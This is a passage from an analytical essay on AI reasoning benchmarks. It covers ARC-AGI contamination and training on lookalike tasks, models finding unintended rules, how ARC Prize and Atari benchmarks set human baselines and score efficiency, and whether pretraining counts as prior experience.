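A small experiment in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) gives better evidence on whether familiarity helps. The researchers replaced the usual digits in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 tasks with other symbols and gave both versions to OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The puzzles were otherwise unchanged, so a solver that used only the patterns should have done equally well on both. GPT-5.2 did substantially worse with the symbols in both runs on both benchmarks. The researchers attribute this to training on ARC tasks in their standard form, though they call the experiment preliminary. Part of the drop might also come from models seeing grids of digits in many places besides ARC.

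ConceptARC is a collection of simpler grid puzzles, public since 2023, that covers 16 concepts such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generates new puzzles on the same concepts, then checked 1,600 of them by hand. On average, the reasoning models they tested solved 54% of the old test inputs but only 31% of the new ones.

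Contamination could explain that gap, although the new puzzles may be harder. In the old counting puzzles, for example, the solver usually draws the count as separate bars, while in the new ones the solver has to lay coloured stripes over the original picture. The models ranked in roughly the same order on both collections, so if contamination raised the old scores, it doesn't seem to have helped a few models more than the rest.

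### Training on lookalike tasks

*ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer can weaken a private test without seeing any of it. The developer asks a model to invent more tasks like the public ones and to solve them, checks the answers automatically, and trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers. The developer then repeats the process with the improved model. Grid puzzles suit this method because a program can check an answer instantly, and the process can produce millions of tasks.

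Suppose a private puzzle has shapes that fall until they touch a line and then take on its colour. A model trained on a million invented puzzles has probably encountered falling shapes and shapes that copy the colour of whatever they touch, and it may well have encountered both together. Even though this exact grid never appeared in its training, the model has very little left to work out.

If the public and private tasks are drawn from the same distribution, a developer can use the public tasks to learn what mix of ideas the private ones draw on, then train a system on many examples covering that mix. Keeping the individual tasks secret doesn't prevent this. Chollet's formula would give the system a lower rating for such practice, but the reported score doesn't account for it.

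Mondorf and colleagues' results give an idea of how much practice can help. One system they trained, VARC, has about 18 million parameters, or adjustable numbers, far fewer than a language model has. When trained on three examples of each new puzzle, it got all ten test inputs right on 2% of the puzzles. When the researchers trained it again on 24 examples of each puzzle, made with their generator, it got all ten right on 58%. The best language model they tested, given three examples, managed 23%. VARC's extra examples came from the same puzzles as the test, so they helped more than examples of similar puzzles would, but they took very little effort to make.

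The winners of the 2025 ARC Prize contest openly relied on machine-made puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* states a belief that leading commercial models have also had comparable practice on the grid format, intentionally or not. The public evidence for this is suggestive at best, and is mainly a remark about colours in Gemini's output and the fact that such training is easy.

ARC-AGI-3 responds to the problem by making its private games unlike the public ones. They use a wider range of mechanics, with little overlap, so a developer who generates a million variations on the 25 public games should still be badly prepared for the private ones. ARC-AGI-2 did nearly the opposite. It matched the difficulty of its public and private sets so that, as ARC Prize explained, results on one would predict results on the other, which made it easy for outsiders to measure their own progress. The public games in ARC-AGI-3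 show people the format, but results on them are much less useful for predicting how a system will score on the private games.

It isn't clear whether the public or the private games are harder. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the private games as significantly harder for both people and machines. In its later testing policy, ARC Prize describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones and expects higher scores on the semi-private set. This matters because ARC Prize treats a shrinking gap between public and semi-private scores as a possible sign of leakage, which makes sense if public scores start out higher. If semi-private scores start out higher, a leak would make the gap grow instead.

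Making the private games different helps only if developers cannot guess what they are like. ARC Prize tries to keep systems built specially for its games off the official leaderboard, but it cannot inspect a company's training data. It therefore prefers widely used commercial models and requires their providers to earn more than $10 million a month, because it assumes that a company with many customers has to make its models good at many things. This gives only partial protection, since a company could still include many small puzzle games when training a general-purpose model.

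ARC Prize has said that the games "can't be memorized" because of its hidden set. This is true of the individual games, but a hidden set does not rule out the kind of preparation that may have weakened the grid puzzles.

### Is anything new to a language model?

Leading language models have trained on a large share of all published text, including many puzzles and descriptions of games. One could argue that no task built from falling objects and matching shapes can be new to them, and that every supposedly novel task rearranges material from their training data.

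The same is true of people, who also approach new problems with old ideas. The important thing is how much a solver still has to work out, and training on text alone seems to leave a fair amount. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, language models without a reasoning stage were still doing poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, more than six years after its release, although they had been trained on about as much text as the reasoning models.

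Some systems do surprisingly well on ARC puzzles without training on general text. CompressARC, which won a 2025 paper award from ARC Prize, starts with random weights and trains only on the puzzle it is solving, yet it solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks. *ARC Is a Vision Problem* (Hu, 2026) reports that VARC reached 60.4% on the same benchmark after training only on ARC data. These results suggest that if the puzzles are familiar to a system, the familiarity comes more from training on similar puzzles than from training on general text.

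In the interactive games, knowledge of existing games sometimes hurt the models' play. ARC Prize reviewed 160 recordings of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 playing the public games and found that both models kept mistaking them for famous ones such as Tetris, Frogger and Sokoban. GPT-5.5 mistook ls20 for Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and wasted actions testing that theory. On the semi-private games, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%.

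That answers the objection for the models of early 2026, but less fully for later ones. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private games in September, and nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of the improvement came from better reasoning and how much from practice on similar games. Whether a task is new depends on what a system has trained on, so outsiders can judge novelty only indirectly as long as companies keep their training data secret.

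### Right answers from unintended rules

A model can also solve a new task without learning the rule its designers intended. Beger and colleagues, including Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who is on ARC Prize's academic panel, studied this with the original ConceptARC. Its 160 puzzles have three test inputs each, which they counted as 480 tasks. They asked OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 for the output grid and the rule behind it in plain words. They then judged whether each rule was the intended one, a different one that also fitted the demonstrations, or wrong.

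In one puzzle, the solver must find the colour in the middle of the input and return it as a single cell. Claude found the values that occur least often, sorted them by number and took the second smallest. This rule fitted the demonstrations and happened to give the right answer, but it depended on which digits stood for which colours. In another puzzle, the solver must remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini sorted the shapes by size, broke ties by colour number, and removed the first two. That rule also fitted all the demonstrations but gave the wrong answer on the test.

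When the models read the puzzles as text and could run Python code, about 27% of the correct answers from o3 and Gemini came with an unintended or wrong rule. The figure was about 19% for Claude and 7% for people. Yet o3 was slightly more accurate than people, at 76% against 73%.

The human figure is uncertain because the researchers could not classify the rules for about 19% of the correct human answers, which people had left out or explained poorly. If all of those rules had been unintended or wrong, the human share of such rules would have been about 26%, close to that of o3 and Gemini. This is unlikely, but the true difference could be much smaller than reported.

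People saw coloured pictures, while the models were given digits. People given only digits might use the same shortcuts as the models, but nobody has tested this. Beger and colleagues reply that they are questioning the inference from high accuracy to human-like abstraction, which other researchers drew from results on the same digits. That seems fair, but it makes the study better evidence about what scores show than about how models and people differ.

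In over 90% of the cases examined, the model's grid matched its stated rule, even when the grid was wrong. The rules are therefore a reasonable guide to how the models reached their answers, although a model could produce an answer in some other way and then describe a rule that fits it. Across three runs, a model's rule got the same classification every time in only a little over half of the cases, so the overall percentages are more reliable than any single example.

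A model that uses an unintended rule still had to find something that fitted demonstrations it may never have seen, so it wasn't relying on recall, but it might fail on the next case. One remedy is to test each rule on more inputs. The new puzzles from Mondorf and colleagues have ten test inputs each. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, the best model in their study, solved at least one input on 93% of the puzzles but all ten on only 23%.

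Careless slips alone would not produce this pattern. The model got 63% of all test inputs right, and if its errors had fallen at random, it would have completed all ten inputs on about 1% of the puzzles. It seems to have understood some puzzles fully and others only in part. When it solved only part of a puzzle, it is hard to tell whether it had the wrong rule or applied the right rule badly. Beger and colleagues found both kinds of error. When they showed o3 the puzzles as images, it stated the intended rule for 40% of them but drew the correct grid for only 29%. Mondorf and colleagues tested only models that anyone can download, so their figures may not hold for the strongest commercial systems.

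The levels of an ARC-AGI-3 game provide a similar check. Claude Opus 4.7 won the first level of the game ka59 in 37 actions while working from the theory that a click teleported its character. This would have counted as a clean success on a single-level test. The theory failed on the second level, which required matching shapes and pushing objects. Opus kept clicking on the targets to "fill" them and never recovered.

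Studies like these depend on material people can inspect. A reader's comment on aiguide, Mitchell's newsletter, points out that researchers need open tasks to find out how a model got its answers, but closed tasks to keep the model from training on them. ARC Prize's own review of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 used only the public games.

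## The human baseline

In 2024, a program built on OpenAI's language model GPT-4o solved 42% of the 400 public evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-1 within two attempts. The average person who tried those tasks solved 60%, 18 points more than the program. But about ten people tried each task, and for 98% of the tasks at least one of them found the answer. That is 56 points above the program's score.

*H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) reports all three numbers. Both comparisons use the same result for the program, but "human" means an average individual in one and the best of a small group in the other.

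### Crowd workers on ARC-AGI-1

LeGris and colleagues recruited 1,729 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. After a tutorial and a quiz, most participants got five random tasks from either the 400 public training tasks or the 400 evaluation tasks. They had three attempts at each task, with no time limit, and learned after each attempt whether it was right. They earned $10, plus $1 if they had solved one randomly chosen task and described their solution adequately.

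With three attempts, people solved 76% of the training tasks and 64% of the evaluation tasks on average. AI systems usually get two attempts, so it is fairer to compare them with people's two-attempt scores of 73% and 60%. About a third of the participants solved every evaluation task they tried, while 17% solved none.

Some of the failures may reflect low effort, since the pay hardly depended on success. About a quarter of the people in the evaluation group left before finishing. LeGris and colleagues counted the missing tasks first as failures and then as successes, which puts the two-attempt average on the evaluation tasks between 52% and 65%.

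*ARC-AGI-2* reports that two people had already attempted the original private tasks and scored much higher, at 97% and 98%. ARC Prize's leaderboard used the 98% as its human result for ARC-AGI-1, although two people are too few to represent the public.

The preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on the semi-private tasks with less computation and 88% with more. *ARC-AGI-2* describes this as passing the "nominal human baseline". Whether o3 had overtaken people depended mostly on which people it was compared with. Both scores are above the crowd workers' average on the evaluation tasks and below the scores of both private testers. These comparisons are rough because the three groups of tasks were different.

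### Several averages for ARC-AGI-2

ARC Prize ran its own human tests for the second version. Between November 2024 and May 2025, 407 people came to supervised sessions, where they worked alone at computers in a conference room. Participants earned $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each task they solved. They tried 1,848 test inputs, many of which ARC Prize later dropped.

These sessions have produced several different answers to the question of how well people do.

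| Human result | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 100% | Tasks in the final benchmark that at least two people solved |
| 75% | Successful attempts, with the results grouped by task |
| 66% | Successful attempts at single test inputs, after selection |
| 62% | Successful attempts at all the inputs tested, including those later dropped |
| 60% | The average that ARC Prize has published |
| About 53% | An outside estimate for the semi-private set |

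People usually quote the 60% figure. For example, the forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* describes it as the score of typical people off the street. Another post, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, points out that it is unclear which tasks this average covers.

The second post is also the source of the 53% estimate. Its author read from a chart that an average of 4.8 people had solved each semi-private task. ARC Prize had said that nine or ten people tried each task, and 4.8 out of 9 is 53%. However, *ARC-AGI-2* reports that between 2 and 10 people tried each task. If the average for this set was eight, the estimate would be 60%.

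OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% on these tasks. That is level with the lowest estimate of the average tester's score, 7 points below ARC Prize's published average, and 47 points below the human score if that is taken to be 100%.

All the averages may understate what people can do. The testers had limited time and earned $5 per solved task, so they could make more money by skipping the hard ones, as the second post notes. The study counted viewing a task for more than five seconds as an attempt, so it recorded a failure if a tester looked at a task for longer than that and then skipped it.

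### First-time players in ARC-AGI-3

For the interactive games, ARC Prize held weekly sessions at a testing centre in San Francisco. Each session lasted 90 minutes and paid about $130, plus $5 for each game finished. Each person saw a game only once and had a single attempt at it, so the recordings show people learning the game rather than repeating a known solution.

By August 2025, more than 1,200 people had played over 3,900 games in ARC Prize's online preview. ARC Prize didn't use these plays for the baseline because someone could have played a game anonymously before logging in, so it couldn't tell whether a recorded first play was really the first.

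The testers were members of the public who had chosen to spend 90 minutes on unfamiliar puzzles. Critics on Hacker News, a technology forum, objected that such volunteers are not ordinary people. Chollet replied in the forum's discussion of *ARC-AGI-3* that many of the testers were unemployed or under-employed, and that other AI benchmarks often use people with doctorates. In the ARC-AGI-2 sessions, performance had no clear statistical relationship with occupation or with experience in mathematics, programming or puzzles. This suggests that the testers' backgrounds matter less than one might expect. The sessions provide little evidence about the effect of volunteering, because every participant had volunteered.

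ARC Prize gives two figures for the number of participants, 458 in the post that released the human data and 486 in the technical paper. The paper also says that exactly ten people tried each game, but the released data for the 25 public games show between 10 and 54 plays per game.

### What "humans solve 100%" means

ARC Prize (2026) launched the benchmark with the words "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The human figure is the share of games that at least two people finished, while the AI figure is an efficiency score. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* cautions that the two are not on the same scale.

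ARC Prize revised or dropped any game that fewer than two testers finished, so the human figure had to be 100%. The figure shows that people can finish the games without training, but not how often they do. ARC Prize has released the data needed to calculate that rate for the public games.

The testers played the 25 public games 342 times and finished 145 of those plays, or about 42%. All 10 people who played r11l finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished bp35 and 2 of 12 finished sp80. In 15 of the games, testers finished fewer than half of their plays. ARC Prize's *Task wa30*, a results page for one of the public games, lists humans at 100%, although only 5 of the 14 people who played that game finished it.

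Many of the players who failed had made substantial progress. In bp35, seven of those who did not finish had completed seven or eight of the nine levels. Others may have given up early. Across all candidate games, half of the unsuccessful attempts lasted less than six minutes, although the designers had aimed for games that people could solve in about 20 minutes. As in the ARC-AGI-2 sessions, the $5 bonus gave players a reason to leave a difficult game and try another.

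In Scientific American's *AI’s Achilles Heel*, an ARC Prize representative says of the benchmarks that "the average human can do these tasks". This is true of ARC-AGI-2 in the sense that somewhat more than half of the human attempts succeeded, but most human plays of the public ARC-AGI-3 games failed.

The rule that two people must finish a game also lets in some very hard games by chance. If only one first-time player in ten can finish a game and ten people try it, the chance that at least two succeed is about 26%. If one player in five can finish it, the chance is about 62%. Some games in the benchmark may therefore be harder for the general public than the testers' successes imply.

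*momom2's shortform* compares contrasting "100% human-solvable" with "<1% AI solved" to p-hacking, the practice of trying different analyses until one gives the desired result. That seems too strong, because ARC Prize explains its rule openly and had a good reason to exclude games that might be impossible. But a reader who sees 100% beside 0.26% will naturally mistake the first number for a typical person's score on the same test.

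### From the second-best player to the median

To score efficiency, ARC Prize also needs a human action count for each level. It takes this count from first-time players rather than using the smallest possible count, because only someone who already knows the game can play without exploring.

At launch in March 2026, the baseline for each level was the second-lowest action count among those players. In April, ARC Prize replaced it with the upper median of the players who completed the level. According to its *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, ARC Prize ranks these players from fewest actions to most and uses the middle player's count. If two players are in the middle, it uses the higher count, so the baseline is the third player's count whether four or five players completed the level.

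In an invented example, six people complete a level in 8, 9, 11, 14, 20 and 35 actions. An AI system completes it in 18.

| | Second-best player | Upper median |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 9 actions | 14 actions |
| System's actions | 18 | 18 |
| Share of human efficiency | 50% | 78% |

The system plays identically in both columns. The official score then squares the ratio, which would turn these figures into 25% and 60%.

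Luck prompted the change. In at least one level, players had to make an early choice without knowing which option led to the shortest route. Those who guessed wrong could no longer reach the lowest action count, however well they played afterwards.

ARC Prize reports that the April changes, which also gave more credit for beating the baseline, raised scores by about half a percentage point. The effect was small because models at the time completed very few levels, and a system that completes most levels could gain much more.

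The launch models' published scores do not isolate the effect of the new baseline. Between March and April, Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 0.25% to 0.50%, but GPT-5.4 fell from 0.26% to 0.20%. A more lenient baseline cannot lower a score, so something else must also have changed, perhaps the runs themselves.

The new rule doesn't change the baseline for levels that only two or three people completed. If two people complete a level, the upper median is the slower of them, who is also the second-best player. If three complete it, the second-best player is the median. In the released data, five of the 25 public games had only two or three finishers, so both rules give the same baseline for their last levels, which count most towards a game's score.

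### Leaving out those who did not finish

Now suppose ten people tried the level in the example and four never completed it. Those four have no action count, so the official baseline excludes them and stays at 14.

One could instead rank the people who did not complete the level last, behind the person who took 35 actions. The upper median of ten people is the sixth, so the baseline would be 35. The system that took 18 actions would then be about 194% as efficient as the typical person who tried the level, though still less efficient than the typical person who completed it.

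ARC Prize has a practical reason for leaving out players who did not complete a level. If at least half of the players fail, the upper median player of the whole group has no action count, so there is nothing to divide by. This would happen on the last level of most public games. Leaving them out means that the baseline on difficult levels describes only the players who were good enough to finish, and a system has to match them to earn full marks.

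A Hacker News user called Imnimo suggested making the scores easier to interpret by calculating what a program would score if it picked one of the human testers at random and copied that person's moves. In the example, with the baseline at 14 and no extra credit for beating it, four of the ten testers would get 100%, the two slower finishers would get 70% and 40%, and the other four would get 0%. The program would therefore score 51% on average, before squaring.

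An AI system that performed exactly like these players would therefore score 51% on this level. The average for only the six who completed it is 85%. ARC Prize has released recordings for the public games, so anyone could repeat the calculation for real players. The result would be a better guide to typical human performance than the 100% on the leaderboard.

### A baseline that no single player set

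ARC Prize sets a separate baseline for each level, so the baselines within one game can come from different people. In another invented example, three players complete a three-level game.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 30 | 20 | 60 |
| Ben | 20 | 10 | 30 | 60 |
| Cleo | 30 | 20 | 10 | 60 |
| Baseline | 20 | 20 | 20 | 60 |

Ben sets the baseline on the first level, Cleo on the second and Ana on the third. The baseline is 20 actions on every level, but each player took half that on one level, matched it on another and exceeded it by half on the third. Under the launch rules, which gave no credit for beating the baseline, each would average 89% before squaring and weighting. The April rules allow up to 115% on a level, which raises that average to 94%. All three still fall short of 100%, although the baseline comes entirely from their own play and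 each matched its total number of actions.

The group of players behind the baseline also changes during a game. In ls20, at least ten of the 13 players completed the first level, but only six completed the last. The first level's baseline includes people who soon got stuck, while the last level's comes only from people who had solved every earlier level. A system that matches the baseline on every level is therefore matching a stronger group of players as the game goes on.

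### Instructions and controls

A fair comparison also requires people and machines to start with the same information. ARC Prize says they did, but they can't have received exactly the same prompt. The models' prompt, which appears in *ARC-AGI-3*, explains that the game will carry out the final action in a reply, and this would make no sense to someone at a keyboard.

A more serious objection is that people knew more than models about what the controls did. The ARC Prize documentation lists the actions for AI agents as ACTION1 to ACTION7, while human players on the website use arrow keys or letter keys. ACTION4 corresponds to the right arrow. A person who sees a right arrow will expect something to move right, but a model that sees only "ACTION4" has to try it to find out what it does, because the prompt doesn't explain the names.

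The disadvantage is probably small, because a model can test four keys in four actions. On a level with a baseline of 14 actions, a model that used four extra actions to test the keys and otherwise played like the median finisher would take 18, which is 78% of human efficiency. The loss would mainly affect the first level of a game, which has the least weight, and wouldn't occur in games that use only clicks.

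The public website also gave people a hint about what to look for. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Game*, the start page of the game ft09, tells visitors to play in order "to discover controls, rules, and goal". The models' prompt tells them to win but doesn't mention that the controls and rules are part of the puzzle. The testers in San Francisco may have seen different wording from the website's, however.

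Hacker News users raised related complaints when the benchmark came out. One listed the "very simplistic prompt" among its faults. The user causal argued that eyesight gives people an advantage, and suspected that humans would also score 0% if they had to play from the text that models receive.

Chollet answered both points in the discussion of *ARC-AGI-3*. On the prompt, he wrote, "If it's AGI, it doesn't need human intervention to adapt to a new task." He said such a system could make or choose any special software or tools it needed. On eyesight, he jokingly offered to test only robots that came to the testing centre and used the screen, keyboard and mouse, which he said would be far harder for current AI.

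The first answer is reasonable if the question is whether a system is AGI, because people manage these games with very little guidance. But it doesn't show that people and models played under equal conditions, which matters for a score that divides human actions by machine actions. A direct test would be to give people the numbered actions and text grids, or give models the labelled keys, and measure how much the action counts change.

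### Human time as a measure of difficulty

A benchmark can also use human performance to grade its tasks by difficulty. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, does this by timing skilled people on a range of tasks. It then estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

Suppose a model succeeds at nearly all the tasks that take people ten minutes, half of those that take an hour and hardly any that take a day. Its time horizon is one hour, whether it spent two minutes or five hours on the one-hour tasks, because the horizon is based on how long people took. In ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, a system that takes twice as many actions to complete a level will usually lose most of its credit for that level.

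The choice of people also affects METR's measure, through the length assigned to each task. If the people who set the times had worked half as fast, every task would count as twice as long, and a model with a one-hour time horizon would have a two-hour horizon for the same successes and failures.

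## Efficiency counted in examples and practice

Sample efficiency is how few examples or interactions a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. Measuring it requires a way to score performance and a count of the examples or interactions used. Researchers who taught machines to play Atari games first compared each machine's score with a person's, and only later began to limit how much the machines could practice.

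The games ran on the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. In 2015 the company DeepMind published DQN (deep Q-network), a program that learned to play 49 of them by trial and error from the screen image and the score. A score of 100 is excellent in some of these games and poor in others, so averaging raw scores would have meant little.

### The human-normalised score

The usual solution measures each score against two reference points:

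```
                      agent's score − random score
normalised score  =  ------------------------------
                       human score − random score
```

The random score, which counts as 0%, is what a program gets by choosing actions at random. The human score, which counts as 100%, comes from a professional games tester who had about two hours of practice on each game.

The subtraction matters because some games give points for almost any action. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists reference scores for Crazy Climber of about 10,780 points for random play and about 35,830 for the tester. Without the subtraction, random play would count as 30% of human skill.

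In Breakout, random play earns 1.7 points and the tester earned 30.5. *NASDAQ* (2026) reports that its program, also called NASDAQ, averaged 17. Its normalised score is therefore (17 − 1.7) / (30.5 − 1.7), or 53%. The same calculation gives very different results in other games.

| Game | Random | Tester | NASDAQ | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 0.1 | 12.1 | 75 | 624% |
| Assault | 222.4 | 742.0 | 676 | 87% |
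| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 17 | 53% |
| Freeway | 0 | 29.6 | 13 | 44% |
| Alien | 227.8 | 7,127.7 | 1,183 | 14% |

The mean of these five percentages is 164%, and the median is 53%. The mean is well above human level even though NASDAQ beat the tester in only one of the five games. Boxing dominates the mean because the tester scored only 12 points there, so each extra point adds about eight percentage points to the Boxing figure.

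DQN's results split in the same way, with a mean of 241% and a median of 93.5% over its 49 games, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015). Some papers, such as *From Observations to Events* (2026), now also report the interquartile mean, which averages only the middle half of the scores.

Those DQN figures come from five-minute tests that began near each game's normal opening. When other researchers started the program from positions in a human expert's games and let it play for up to 30 minutes, the mean fell to 122% and the median to 47.5%. DQN may have relied partly on memorised sequences of moves, which can work when a game always begins the same way.

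Scores also depend on which humans a program is compared with. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that LBC, one of the highest-scoring Atari programs, averages more than 11,000% when compared with a human tester. LBC averages 77% on a scale that uses human world records instead and caps extreme results.

### Practice that the score leaves out

DQN had far more practice than the tester, a difference the normalised score does not account for. Lake and colleagues (2017) calculated in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* that DQN's 200 million frames of each game amount to about 924 hours of play, compared with the tester's two hours. DQN also replayed each frame from memory about eight more times.

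They illustrated the difference with Frostbite, a game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes and has to get inside before time runs out. After its 924 hours, DQN scored less than 10% of the tester's score. Two of the paper's authors watched two minutes of expert play on YouTube and then tried the game themselves. Within 20 minutes, each had played a game that beat the tester's average of 4,335 points.

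Frostbite is an unfavourable example for DQN, which matched or beat the tester on 29 of its 49 games. Two researchers are also not a representative sample of the public. But the gap in practice time was the same in every game. DQN also started from scratch in each game, so it practised for about 45,000 hours in total across the 49 games, while a person can use what they learn in one game in the next.

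Later programs practised even more. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) describes training runs that grew from 10 billion frames to 100 billion. A person would need 52.7 years of continuous play to see 100 billion frames, which is longer than Atari games had existed. The review suggests dividing a program's mean normalised score by the number of frames it trained on.

That ratio depends heavily on when training stops. An improved version of DQN reached 46% of the tester's Frostbite score after 231 hours and 83% after the full 924. Dividing score by hours gives 0.20 percentage points per hour at 231 hours and 0.09 at 924, so the same program looks about half as efficient when it trains for longer. It is safer to fix the amount of practice and compare scores, or to fix the score and compare the practice each learner needed.

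### Two hours of play

The Atari 100k test limits a program's practice to 100,000 actions in each of 26 games. Each action lasts four frames, so the limit is 400,000 frames, or about 1 hour and 50 minutes of play per game. *Pretraining Representations for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes this as roughly the amount of practice the human testers had.

EfficientZero was the first program to pass the human level on this budget by both averages, with a mean of 190% and a median of 116%, according to *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021). However, it beat the human score in only 14 of the 26 games. DQN had used 500 times as much data. EfficientZero learns to predict how a game will respond to its actions and uses those predictions to look several moves ahead.

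The table sets EfficientZero beside three later programs, whose figures come from *DyMoDreamer* (2025).

| Program | Year | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientZero | 2021 | 190% | 116% |
| DreamerV3 | 2023 | 125% | 49% |
| DIAMOND | 2024 | 146% | 37% |
| DyMoDreamer | 2025 | 157% | 71% |

DIAMOND has a higher mean score than DreamerV3 but a lower median, so even their ranking depends on the choice of average. The three later programs do not search through future moves while playing, which saves computation but probably lowers their scores. In mid-2025, *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) still named EfficientZero V2, which does search, as the best on this test. Researchers still use the test, and recent examples include *JEDI* (2026) and *NASDAQ*.

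Limiting people and programs to two hours of play does not equalise what they already know, as the game Freeway shows. The player guides a chicken across a busy road and scores only on reaching the other side. A person sees the road and tries to cross it. Random button presses almost never get the chicken across, so a program that knows nothing about roads may never discover that points exist. In *DyMoDreamer*'s comparison, four of the six programs scored zero and the human score was 30.

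A developer can also supply such knowledge without using any of the budget. *Pretraining Representations for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* kept the limit of 100,000 steps but applied it only to practice after the program had learned from existing recordings of play.

### What the solver learned before the test

The same problem arises with grid puzzles, where a solver's efficiency depends on whether we count everything it has ever learned from or only what it sees during the task. Each puzzle supplies a handful of demonstrations, but Vahdati and colleagues note that the winners of the 2025 ARC Prize contest needed hundreds of thousands of machine-made examples to reach 24% on ARC-AGI-2.

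| Learner | Before the task | During the task |
|---|---|---|
| DQN on one Atari game | Nothing | 924 hours of play |
| EfficientZero on one Atari game | Nothing | About 2 hours of play |
| 2025 contest winner on a grid puzzle | Hundreds of thousands of similar puzzles | A few demonstrations |
| Language model on a grid puzzle | Trillions of words, perhaps many similar puzzles | A few demonstrations |
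| Adult on a grid puzzle | Years of life and whatever evolution supplied | A few demonstrations |

The language model's row is disputed because it depends on how one counts pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict vast amounts of text. Language models are extremely inefficient learners if pretraining counts as experience, but they may be fairly efficient if it does the job that evolution did for people.

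The main argument for counting training text is how much of it there is. BabyLM, a research challenge that began in 2023, limits entrants to 100 million words of training text, roughly the most that a child hears by the age of 13. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, or word fragments, which is about 11 trillion words. A child would need more than a million years to hear that many. The text also includes rule books, puzzle solutions and video game guides, and people would consider a human candidate very well prepared after reading all of it.

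People do not start from nothing either. Lake and colleagues point out that two-month-old infants already expect objects to persist and move along smooth paths. A neural network usually starts with random numbers and has to learn such expectations from data. On this view, pretraining replaces both evolution and childhood, and a fair test of learning begins when the model meets the new task. Word counts also leave out most of what a child takes in, since by 13 a child has spent roughly 60,000 waking hours seeing, touching and moving things.

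The comparison with evolution has a weakness, because evolution passes on very little information directly. The human genome has about three billion letters, each one of four kinds, so it holds at most about 750 megabytes. Its counterpart in a language model would be the trained weights, not the training text. The weights of the largest Llama 3 model take up about 800 gigabytes, roughly a thousand times as much. Pretraining text also describes Tetris in detail, a game evolution never prepared anyone for.

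In 2016, a reviewer of Lake and colleagues' paper complained that the Frostbite comparison was unfair to the machine, since people bring years of experience to a new game and DQN brought none. Lake and colleagues agreed and replied that this was their point. "People never start completely from scratch", they wrote, so machines that learn like people would need rich prior knowledge too. Language models now have such knowledge, and critics make the opposite complaint, that they have too much of it.

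Chollet's formula divides by both priors and experience, so it avoids the choice of which to call pretraining. In practice, whether to count pretraining depends on the purpose of the measurement. A company that wants to know how quickly a finished model will pick up an unfamiliar task can ignore it, but a scientist comparing learning methods has to count it, because otherwise the method with the most data will tend to look the most efficient.

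### People and models in unfamiliar games

In *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), including Chollet, propose measuring this kind of learning with games that people find intuitive and whose rules or goals are hidden. They recommend limiting the number of attempts, or counting how many a learner needs to reach the human average. Because games soon stop being new, they want a process that keeps producing new ones.

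*AI GameStore* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) presented a first version. A language model wrote simplified versions of 100 popular games from Apple's App Store and Steam, and people corrected the results. 106 people each played ten of the games, for two minutes per game. Seven models played all 100 for two minutes of game time each, with the game paused every second while they chose their moves.

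The best model reached 8.5% of the median human score. This is a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores instead of adding them, with any score below 1% counted as 1%. A model that scored 25% on 65 games and zero on the other 35 would get about 8% this way, compared with about 17% using an ordinary mean. The models failed almost completely on 30 to 40% of the games. Slow reactions don't seem to explain the gap, since puzzles and turn-based games gave similar results. The models tested included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken.

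Other experiments count steps instead of fixing the time. In *Reason to Play*, Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026) used recordings of 32 people who learned unfamiliar grid games while in a brain scanner. They gave the same games to eight reasoning models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families, as text that named objects only by colour. People solved 75% of the levels, while the models, given some general hints about such games, solved between 11% and 65%.

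When the models did win a level, they usually took about as many steps as people. EfficientZero V2, a strong Atari learner, needed orders of magnitude more steps. It had to learn each game from scratch, whereas the reasoning models were already pretrained and had no further training on the games. This is good evidence that pretraining makes later learning faster, but it cannot settle whether pretraining should count as practice.

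The models made less use of a first win than people did. People took a median of 32 steps to win the same level again, and the models took 45 to 88. Some models repeated their first winning route exactly, even after describing a shorter one in their reasoning.

Guo, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning*, studied longer practice in three games with known rules. One was a small version of Othello, in which beginners tend to flip as many discs as possible and later learn that this can weaken their position. The researchers kept data from 32 people, who each played at least 11 games. Nearly all improved on most measures. Four AI agents designed to learn from their own past games played 128 games each, but their gains were erratic and often disappeared. The agents wrote down sensible strategic advice but did not reliably follow it.

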